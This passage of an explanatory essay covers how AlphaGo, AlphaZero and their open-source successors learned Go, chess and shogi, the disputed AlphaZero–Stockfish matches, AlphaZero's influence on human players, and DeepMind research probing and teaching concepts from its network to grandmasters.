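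Part of the trouble was the last four moves of the textbook sequence, in which White pushed under Black's wall along the second line, Black blocked, White connected, and Black repaired the wall with a solid shape called a tiger's mouth. AlphaGo Master left out these moves and played elsewhere. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Hui (2017) explain that this leaves the corner slightly less secure but gives Black only moderate influence. If Black attacks the corner later, White can still make it live with correct play, according to *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021) on the Go blog resigning in sente. Another Black move there therefore gains little, and Black's wall still has its weak point.

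So the old judgement was partly right, since the textbook line does give Black too much. But players were wrong to treat its last four moves as part of the invasion. Lin calls this a blind spot, because everyone who had learned the joseki played those moves automatically.

Master introduced the early invasion to the public before AlphaGo Zero appeared. The American Go Association reports that Michael Redmond counted it in only two of Master's 60 online games, but about 40 times in a later set of 50 self-play games. AlphaGo Zero's games are evidence that a program can find the invasion without starting from human play. However, the two programs followed it with different moves. Posters on the forum Life in 19x19 looked for Master's shortened line in the published AlphaGo Zero games and found only Master playing it.

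The games between the two programs contain a better example of an addition to human knowledge. In *AlphaGo Zero*, another Life in 19x19 thread, the strong amateur Uberdude describes a sequence that starts when one player approaches a 4-4 stone from both sides. The stone's owner captures a few stones inside and gets a solid group, while the opponent gets useful forcing moves on the outside. Uberdude found no earlier example in a database of professional games. The sequence appeared in 8 of 20 published games, and AlphaGo Zero made the capture each time.

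AlphaGo Zero won seven of those eight games, which Uberdude took as a sign that it evaluated the sequence better than Master did. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master at about that rate anyway, so the results provide no real evidence about the sequence, including whether it favours either side. The sequence is new, and two very strong programs both played it.

### Why ladders came late

A ladder is a chase that beginners learn in their first lessons. The attacker leaves a stone with one liberty. The defender extends and has two, the attacker fills one of them, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole chain. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the chain usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a trail of weak stones. A person can often predict the outcome by following the diagonal and checking for stones in the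 way.

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. By 70 hours it was playing games with several battles at once, and one of these games ended in a half-point win. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only late in training, long after the basics, even though people find ladders easier.

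This is partly because a ladder can run for 30 moves or more, and a search with 1,600 visits reaches that depth only if the network already gives the forced replies high priors. Otherwise the search spreads its visits over other moves and relies on the value network to evaluate the ladder without playing it out.

The network's design makes that judgement difficult. Each layer combines a point with its immediate neighbours, so information moves one point per layer. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had about 40 layers, enough to cross the board, but it still had to learn to carry the right information along a diagonal of any length. Tian and colleagues suspect that networks of this type memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. Self-play may also provide few complete examples, since a competent player rarely plays out a losing ladder.

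Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its mistake rate fluctuated and never reached zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later used more than 1.6 million examples from online games to test whether a small added output could predict a ladder's result from a trained network's internal activations. It also found that AlphaZero-like programs have difficulty recognising ladders fully.

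Despite these mistakes, ELF OpenGo beat top professionals. An early version won all 20 of its games against four players ranked in the world's top 30, with 50 seconds per move against opponents who had no time limit. During some games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. Tian and colleagues link these drops to weaknesses such as misreading ladders, a tactic that beginners know.

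Tian and colleagues also expected self-play to learn the endgame first and work backwards, but they found only a weak effect. ELF OpenGo learned the first 60 moves somewhat later than the rest, which they attributed to a problem early in training, and it learned moves 61 to 120 at almost the same rate as moves 121 to 180. When the network learns a pattern probably depends more on how easily it can represent the pattern than on how near the pattern is to the end of the game. Local shapes that recur in every game are easy to represent, while a ladder is harder because it depends on an exact sequence of moves and perhaps on one distant stone.

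### Did other programs reach the same choices?

Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method, provides the best evidence on openings because it published millions of training games. *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (361points, 2018), an analysis by a Go player, compares the corner patterns of about 110 successive versions. The 3-3 invasion was rare in the first third of these versions but then became the most common pattern, and variations of it took the top 12 places. Even the 1-1 invasion still appeared about once in 250,000 patterns, probably because of the random choices in the first 30 moves.

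According to sorin's *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, Leela Zero began by playing the old textbook line against the invasion and abandoned it, then found Master's shortened version and largely abandoned that too. By early 2018 it preferred the double hane, a joseki people already knew, in which the defender takes the corner back and lets the invader capture a stone outside.

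361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* shows the invasion falling to tenth and then twelfth place within two versions of Leela Zero in May 2018, while approaches to the 4-4 stone from outside, long popular with human players, moved to the top. The project had begun testing ELF OpenGo's network earlier that month, and that network had beaten Leela Zero's best 402–29. The article leaves open whether ELF caused the change. Wu notes that Leela Zero trained at various points on data from ELF networks, so later agreement between the two is not independent.

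The reproductions support the claim that an early 3-3 invasion is playable, but not that it is the best move. A small change in evaluation can make a move much more popular, because the search concentrates its visits on whichever move looks slightly better. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) presumes that AlphaGo Zero discarded some joseki because it had discovered they were suboptimal. Leela Zero's reversals make that less certain, at least for sequences whose values are close.

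Where the programs agree, the reason may be that they share a search method, a type of network and a training cycle. The forum member sorin was surprised by how many of AlphaGo's unusual patterns turned up in Leela Zero, and wondered whether they were truths about Go or products of the training algorithm. Bill Spight, another forum member, expected some of both, since early accidents can shape a program's later development as they have shaped human theory.

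## AlphaZero's chess and shogi

In chess, AlphaZero had to compete with programs that were already far stronger than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty years later, one of the strongest programs was Stockfish, an open-source project that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In shogi, where programs had only recently begun to beat the best players, AlphaZero's opponent was Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. Chess players were used to computers finding moves that people had missed, but AlphaZero could also find moves that the existing programs had missed.

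Silver and colleagues allowed 800 visits per move in AlphaZero's training games, which took 40 milliseconds in chess and 80 in shogi. The 44 million chess games took nine hours, so AlphaZero averaged more than 1,300 games a second. At first it moved almost at random, and nearly every game was a draw under the rule that ends play after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Sadler and Regan (2019), who had access to DeepMind's researchers and unpublished games, explain in *Game Changer* that occasional accidental wins gave the network its first information about which positions were good. By the end of training, 70 to 80 per cent of games were draws because both sides played well.

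AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after about two. Newspapers emphasized the four hours, but Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the figure "highly misleading" in a statement published by Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. He had a point because the training games ran on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to play them.

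### The disputed match

DeepMind announced the first results in December 2017. AlphaZero had played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White, who moves first, and 3 of 50 with Black.

Romstad considered the result "not particularly meaningful". Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, which made useless the work Stockfish's developers had put into improving how it chose when to spend longer on a move. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation), far more than anyone had properly tested. It also had too little memory for its hash table, which stores positions the program has already analysed so that it doesn't have to analyse them again. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that, at 70 million positions a second and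 ten bytes each, Stockfish would fill its one gigabyte in less than two seconds and then start overwriting it.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing Stockfish's machine to a laptop and AlphaZero's to a supercomputer. He also called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had to play without its usual book of prepared openings, though he didn't think a book would have changed the winner (*Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*).

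The full paper, published a year later, reported a new match under better conditions. Silver and colleagues copied Stockfish's setup from the 2016 championship. The Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* page lists the details.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
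| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Stockfish could now manage its own time, while AlphaZero simply spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. Stockfish also had tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces.

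Romstad had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 per cent to a little over 57, which cuts its Elo lead from about 100 points to about 52. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* gives 104 points for the second match and calls the result roughly unchanged, but that figure doesn't fit 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. The critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although longer thinking time also produces more draws and would have narrowed the gap anyway. AlphaZero still won the second match, so any critics who thought Stockfish would win under fair conditions were wrong.

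In DeepMind's other test matches, AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish, and won again from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. Stockfish won a substantial number of games with White in that match (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*), partly because DeepMind had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to stop the two programs from repeating the same game.

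The hardware complaint can't be fully settled, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero would be far too slow without them or something similar. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full paper, puts the speed of one of the program's four TPUs at roughly that of a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy. Games in which AlphaZero had less time than its opponent are more useful evidence. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it was examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long. To explain AlphaZero's win with a tenth of the time, its hardware advantage would have to outweigh a tenfold disadvantage in thinking time. The remaining weakness is that DeepMind ran every match itself and never released the program, so nobody else could repeat the matches.

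### Why it valued positions differently

Chess players count material on a scale where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Stockfish 8 started from a more refined version of this scale, then added or subtracted small amounts for factors such as king safety and mobility (how many squares the pieces can move to).

AlphaZero's value network has no separate entry for material. Matthew Lai, one of its developers, told Sadler and Regan why this might matter. A traditional program applies its mobility bonus in every position, including many where mobility is irrelevant, so its programmers have to keep the bonus small. A neural network can learn when mobility matters and weight it heavily only in those positions. AlphaZero also has no particular reason to hold on to its pieces, since its training rewards only the result.

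Sadler and Regan also suspect that the search contributes to the style. Because AlphaZero averages over the lines it has examined, it should tend to favour positions with many good continuations. This may explain why its play looks intuitive to people, but the effect of the search is hard to separate from that of the network.

In one of the 2018 games, AlphaZero's search corrected the policy network's initial ranking of moves. AlphaZero had sacrificed two pawns and was choosing its 30th move. The policy network gave a bishop retreat a prior of 30 per cent and a central pawn push only 10 per cent. After just 64 visits, the estimated score was 87 per cent for the push and 60 per cent for the retreat. AlphaZero eventually played the push and won.

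### Three habits

Sadler and Regan describe a good many recurring themes in AlphaZero's chess, and three of them account for most of its reputation.

The first is the advance of a rook's pawn, one of the two pawns that start on the outer edges of the board. Players often leave the one in front of their own castled king unmoved to help shelter the king. AlphaZero frequently advanced its rook's pawn on the side where the opponent's king had castled, stopping two rows from the far edge and leaving it there. A white pawn on h6 attacks g7, one of the few squares a black king on g8 might escape to. The pawn is useful even without an immediate threat, because the king's lack of escape squares remains a problem for the rest of the game, even after the queens have been traded.

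AlphaZero also made sacrifices that took many moves to produce an advantage. Human players sacrifice pieces for an attack too, but usually when they can see roughly how they will regain the material. AlphaZero would give up a pawn or more in the opening and then gradually improve its position. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's best players, noticed that in most of the 2017 games, Stockfish's evaluation stayed steady for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning, then dropped sharply.

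The third habit is restricting the opponent's pieces, which was often the purpose of the sacrifices. In a game that Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", AlphaZero, playing Black, had a far-advanced queenside pawn that Sadler considered one of its best assets. AlphaZero let White's knight take the pawn while its own kingside pawns advanced and shut the white king into a corner. It then exchanged White's active pieces and left the passive ones on the board. By the end, White's knight stood on a square that looked good but where it could do nothing, and White could not stop a black pawn from promoting.

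This picture of AlphaZero is based on selected games. DeepMind published only ten games from the 2017 match, all of them wins, and four of the ten begin with much the same pawn sacrifice. Most of the games in both matches were draws. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), Peter Heine Nielsen, who led the analysts working for then world champion Magnus Carlsen, notes that AlphaZero favored the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings, when playing Black. That choice doesn't fit a program that simply favors risk, and Nielsen could see no reason for it except that the Berlin is a good opening.

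### A queen in the corner

All three habits appear in one of the ten games from 2017, in which AlphaZero played White. Chess players name squares with a letter for the column (a to h, from White's left) and a number for the row (1 to 8, from White's side).

On move 6 AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5, and two moves later Stockfish won a pawn there. In return, AlphaZero developed its pieces quickly. It moved its queen to the side where Stockfish had just castled, and on move 14 it advanced a pawn to e5, driving a black knight to the edge of the board.

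AlphaZero's pawn on e5 was key to the next phase because it guarded d6 and f6, two squares deep in Black's half (pawns capture diagonally forwards). AlphaZero moved a rook to d6 and then to f6, in among Black's pieces. Players normally keep their rooks at a distance because less valuable pieces can easily chase them away. Black's dark-squared bishop was the piece best able to do that, and AlphaZero exchanged it on move 26. Three moves later, AlphaZero had rooks on d6 and f6 and its queen on h6, close to the black king. In *Game changer*, a magazine column on Sadler and Regan's book, Keene (2019) observes that White had no immediate winning combination but that Black could hardly move.

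AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42, after the queen had moved out of the way. Meanwhile, Stockfish harassed White with its own queen, which captured the pawn on e5 on move 44 and left Stockfish two pawns ahead. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and Stockfish retreated it to h8, in the corner beside its king.

On move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, Black's only remaining useful piece. This left AlphaZero four points behind on the usual scale of piece values. Two moves later it moved its other rook to f6, blocking the black queen's diagonal out of the corner. The queen could still move to g7, where the pawn on h6 would take it, or capture the rook and be recaptured by the white queen. After Black moved a rook to f8, the black king couldn't move either.

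Stockfish could do little except push pawns and move its other rook. AlphaZero brought up another pawn to guard the rook on f6. On move 56 Stockfish gave up its queen for that rook, leaving it with two rooks against a queen and a bishop. It lost four moves later.

The queen was worth almost nothing in this position, although a queen counts for 9 points on the scale. Stockfish 8 deducted points for immobile pieces, but the deductions had to be small for the reason Lai gives. The game comes from the match with the disputed settings, which included a one-minute limit. Sadler tested whether that limit caused the queen's retreat to h8, and his engines chose the same retreat even after six hours or more of analysis.

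### Precedents among human players

All three habits have human precedents, and Sadler and Regan give some of them. In a 2007 win over Vasily Ivanchuk, the teenage Carlsen advanced his rook's pawn on moves 15 and 16, then fixed a pawn on e5 and put a bishop on f6, next to Black's king. In 2000 Judit Polgar placed a queen on f6 against Laurent Fressinet, pinning down Black's king and rook while she prepared the decisive attack with her last rook. AlphaZero's rook on the same square reminded Sadler of this game. Sacrificing for the initiative is older than either game, and several people compared AlphaZero with Kasparov.

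In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov (2018) admits he enjoyed seeing AlphaZero play in a dynamic style "like my own", when people had expected perfect chess to consist of endless dry manoeuvring. He argues that ordinary programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but that AlphaZero taught itself, so "its style reflects the truth".

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If so, many different moves in a typical position lead to a draw, and a program could choose among them in a cautious or an adventurous style without being any less correct. AlphaZero drew more than 90 per cent of its games against itself at tournament speed. Its habits create difficult positions for an opponent that can make mistakes, and Stockfish 8, which relied heavily on material, made mistakes in those positions.

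The matches show that such play works far more often than people had thought. Nielsen says most experts would have considered long-term sacrifices of this kind impossible against Stockfish until they saw them succeed. Human players already had the ideas, but they could not reliably tell when a sacrifice was sound, and the strongest engines available rated many sound ones as mistakes.

During training, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human openings. It later dropped some of them, and Lai says this was often because it had found a way to refute them. But as with the corner sequences in Go, a decline in how often AlphaZero played an opening is only weak evidence that it had refuted it.

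### Shogi and the wandering king

AlphaZero's shogi results were more lopsided than its chess results, partly because draws are rare in shogi. In the 2017 match against Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. In later tests reported by Silver and colleagues, it won 91.2 per cent of games overall and 98.2 per cent when it moved first, which implies about 84 per cent when it moved second. It also won under the much shorter time limits of the 2017 computer championship, and it beat another leading program, Aperyqhapaq. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it won 46 per cent of its games.

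Shogi players can drop captured pieces back onto any empty square near the enemy king, so a king can come under attack from a piece that was not on the board a moment earlier. Players therefore usually spend their first moves taking the king from the middle of the back row towards one side and placing gold and silver generals, short-range pieces that defend well, close around it. This formation is called a castle. There are dozens of named castles, and beginners learn early that starting a fight before finishing one often loses the game.

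In shogi, AlphaZero sometimes moved its king towards the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, the first player to hold all seven major shogi titles of the time, studied its games for DeepMind. He said that such moves go against shogi theory and seem, to a human, to put AlphaZero in danger, but "incredibly it remains in control of the board" (quoted in DeepMind, 2018).

DeepMind does not explain why this worked. One possibility is that a king in the middle can run in either direction, while a king in a castle can get trapped behind its own defenders. In chess, according to Nielsen's account of *Game Changer*, AlphaZero also tended to keep more free squares around its king than traditional engines did. Exact calculation must also help. A person with an exposed king has to check every possible drop on every turn, and one oversight can lose the game, so a castle may be sensible for people even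 if a program can manage without one.

There is also less evidence for shogi than for chess. The paper includes only ten of the shogi games against Elmo, and Elmo may have been bad at attacking a king in the open. In the 2017 match, DeepMind had also switched off Elmo's setting for a rule that lets a player claim a win by bringing the king into the opponent's camp with enough pieces, so that match is a poor guide to how advanced kings would do under full tournament rules.

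AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move.

### What human players took over

Eight top grandmasters interviewed by Chess.com in December 2017 disagreed about what AlphaZero would change. Nakamura expected very little difference. Sergey Karjakin offered $100,000 on the spot for access to the program.

Carlsen is the best-known example of AlphaZero's influence. In June 2019 he said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and gave some of the credit to AlphaZero and some to the young Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen discusses several examples from Carlsen's games. That month, against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn to h6, leaving Black's bishop stuck in the corner on h8. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost at that point despite an extra pawn, although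 Mamedyarov managed to draw. Later that year, against Levon Aronian, Carlsen castled on the side where he had fewer pawns to protect his king. This left his king more mobile than Aronian's, with four free squares instead of two. That game was also drawn. Carlsen castled in the same way against Fabiano Caruana, and against Maxim Matlakov he used an opening idea from one of AlphaZero's games with Stockfish.

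Nielsen is in a better position than almost anyone to know where Carlsen's ideas came from. Still, his account is an anecdote about one player, told by a member of that player's team, with games picked because they fit. Carlsen was already pushing rook's pawns in 2007, before AlphaZero existed. Nielsen also describes a game in which players missed this kind of idea. Two months before their June game, Mamedyarov, playing Black against Carlsen, could have pushed his rook's pawn to h3, as Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would have done. Mamedyarov chose another move, and neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the pawn push.

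Measuring adoption would mean counting how often strong players pushed the rook's pawn, or castled into the open, before and after December 2017. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AlphaZero alone, because from 2018 anyone could download a program that used its method. DeepMind later tested more directly whether grandmasters could learn specific ideas from AlphaZero.

Shogi offers firmer evidence that engines changed professional play, though not that AlphaZero did. In 2020 the Japan Shogi Association gave its Kozo Masuda Award, a prize for new ideas in play, to the Elmo castle, a compact formation that shelters the king. Professionals had picked it up from Elmo, the engine AlphaZero defeated, while AlphaZero was showing that a king could do without a castle. The Elmo castle takes few moves to build, so the player can attack early.

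*将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study by 古作 of how shogi programs affected the choice of openings, compares the official records of professional games from April 2011 to March 2022 with games between the leading programs. According to its subtitle, professionals imitate some of the programs' strategies but also keep choosing the ranging rook, a family of openings that programs rate poorly. This is reasonable, because an opening that is slightly worse against perfect play may be no worse against a human opponent who knows it less well.

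### The engines that came after

AlphaZero never entered a public tournament. Volunteers rebuilt it from the published papers as Leela Chess Zero, which began competing in 2018. Pete noticed that Leela, like AlphaZero, often placed a lone pawn deep in the opponent's position, and that the two programs had apparently learned this independently. Since Leela copies AlphaZero's method, the resemblance mainly shows that the habit was not an accident of one training run.

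Sadler recalls in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* a game in which AlphaZero pushed its rook's pawn so that it could swing a rook across the board along the third rank. None of his engines rated the plan highly at the time, and it took him a while to understand it himself.

Stockfish then caught up by adopting a small neural network in 2020. Programmers had invented this type of network for shogi and designed it to run fast on ordinary processors. A few years later Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation, and by then much of the network's training data came from Leela's self-play games. But Stockfish kept alpha-beta search, the traditional method in which the best line alone decides the evaluation. It won the TCEC finals from 2020 into 2025, usually with Leela in second place.

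Silver and colleagues concluded from their matches that AlphaZero's success cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. They were right that another kind of search could win, but Stockfish's recovery suggests that AlphaZero's learned evaluation mattered more than its search method. In 2017, Romstad doubted that hobbyists could ever afford to train such networks but thought a large group of volunteers might manage it, which is more or less what happened.

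Recent versions of Stockfish are almost certainly stronger than AlphaZero was, although nobody can test them against it. AlphaZero was about 52 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 8, and recent versions are ahead of Stockfish 8 by several times that margin. This comparison assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, which is usually fair in chess, at least for gaps this large.

People now use several of AlphaZero's habits to describe engine chess in general. A later book on engine chess, published by New In Chess, has chapters on advancing the rook's pawn, on entrenched pieces, and on exchanging active pieces to leave the opponent with passive ones. Its list of playing themes begins with defence, the side of engine chess that AlphaZero's famous wins show least. Today's top engines defend so well that games from the normal starting position nearly always end in a draw, and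 tournament organisers have to use lopsided openings to get any wins. Against these engines, both AlphaZero's sacrifices and quieter play would mostly lead to draws. DeepMind later found that a version of AlphaZero rewarded for variety could play well in several styles.

In shogi, the trend has gone the other way. At the 36th World Computer Shogi Championship, in May 2026, the program that moved first won 83.9 per cent of the games in the final league, according to Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. Eight programs took part, so the figure probably comes from only 28 games. Some people at the event worried that programs might eventually find a way for the first player to win every time, which would leave the second player with no good style to choose.

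## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Carlsen and other players learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, so they could learn only the ideas they recognised in its moves. Researchers at DeepMind also looked for ideas in the program's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network computes when choosing a move. They first looked for ideas that chess players already had. A later project searched for ideas that players lacked and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

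### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned concepts that people use, such as mobility and king safety. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of one layer's activations. They fitted the weights to predict a known quantity, such as whether the player to move still had both bishops, and then checked the predictions on 30,000 positions they had held back. If a probe predicts well, the layer contains the information in a simple form.

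The concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and from 116 functions that the researchers wrote. For each concept, they fitted separate probes to every layer of the network at many points in a million-step training run. In many cases the probes did poorly until about step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. Probes on an untrained network did badly, so training made the information readable.

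McGrath and colleagues also used the difference in piece counts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the pieces' textbook values. When they used broader concepts from the chess engine Stockfish instead, material and space mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world champion from 2000 to 2007, described a similar order after reviewing games between successive versions, before he had seen the other results. The version at 16,000 steps lost all 100 games to the one at 32,000, and Kramnik thought this was because it misjudged material. He thought later versions improved mainly at judging which attacks would work.

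AlphaZero never saw a human game, and its reward depended only on the result, but it still learned much of what chess teachers teach. The probes can't show that the network uses this knowledge, though. For instance, Stockfish's "imbalance" measure can be read from the early layers but has almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation.

Probes also can't find anything that people haven't already defined. Their accuracy stopped rising halfway through the network, and for Stockfish's measure of threats it fell back as AlphaZero became stronger. The later layers might therefore contain ideas that have no human name, or they might just turn an evaluation into a choice of move. McGrath and colleagues tried sorting the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. They end their paper by asking whether people could learn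 something new from the network.

### Finding a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including several of the same researchers, took up that question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. The researchers treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a player choose moves, and represent it as a concept vector, a direction in the space of one layer's activations. They measure how strongly a position shows the concept by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding the products.

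A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an idea that nobody has described. Schut and colleagues got around this by using AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search ends up preferring one line of play and rejecting others, and something about the positions along the preferred line presumably makes it better. The researchers ran the positions from both lines through the network and looked for the sparsest vector that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

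minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines, T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which should remove information irrelevant to the concept. In practice, the inequality needs a positive margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

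Suppose a layer had only three activations and the required margin was 1. At the first step, subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives 0, 2 and −3. The vector that meets the margin with the smallest sum of absolute weights has a weight of −1/3 on the third activation and zero on the others. At the second step the differences are 0, 1 and 0, so that vector fails because its margin is 0. The smallest vector that works for both steps has a weight of 1 on the second activation only. Each additional step can rule out vectors that fit the earlier steps by chance.

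For the same reason, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later from the preferred one. They also reversed the inequality to capture plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. But layer 19, one of the two layers they searched, has 16,384 activations, so a great many vectors satisfy the inequalities from a single position. Many of them probably fit only that position.

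Schut and colleagues took the positions from AlphaZero's own games, picking those in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. With a gap of that size, the stronger version is expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Selecting positions this way favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, which are less likely to be the basic ones that McGrath had found with probes.

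In one of the positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieved the pressure on the king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

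### Which concepts survived

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if another network could learn it. For each vector they collected prototypes, positions in which the preferred and rejected lines also satisfy the inequalities. The student was the latest AlphaZero snapshot whose first choice of move matched the final network's in less than a fifth of cases. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

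Students learned the remaining concepts quickly. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. However, students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. Part of the benefit therefore came from the prototypes being better teaching material in general, and the same could be true for people.

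The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They applied singular value decomposition to the data from each collection to find a set of basic directions that can be combined to rebuild it. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from k of AlphaZero's directions, and again from k of the human ones. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every value of k they tried. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2 per cent of the original vectors.

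The two collections also provided the paper's most general evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. For each collection, the researchers measured the rank of the network's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw input positions had almost equal ranks of 728 and 730, so greater variety in the positions does not seem to explain the gap.

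A higher rank shows that AlphaZero's games make the network respond in more ways than human games do. The additional directions may not matter for choosing good moves, and a direction missing from human games may correspond to a plan that players understand but rarely get to use. The comparison also favours AlphaZero, because its network trained on positions like those in its own games and probably makes finer distinctions among them. The two ranks don't measure how much the two sets of directions overlap, so human games could contain some that AlphaZero's games lack. The novelty filter shares most of these weaknesses because it relies on the same network and the same kind of comparison. Neither result can establish that an idea is new to grandmasters, so it makes sense to ask them.

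### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The preprint names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero closely for the paper with McGrath. Schut and colleagues do not reveal who got which score, to protect the players' privacy.

In phase 1, each grandmaster looked for the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new positions for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which positions belonged together. Each grandmaster received different concepts because the researchers could not know in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

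The grandmasters worked at home and had two hours for phase 1, one for phase 2 and two for phase 3. With 12 puzzles per phase, that is ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per person includes the repeats in phase 2, so each player tried to solve 24 to 31 different positions.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
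| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal article gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than the 7 of 15 in the same table. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

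The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

The paper's best example comes from a concept on which one grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In a phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3 on move 9, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

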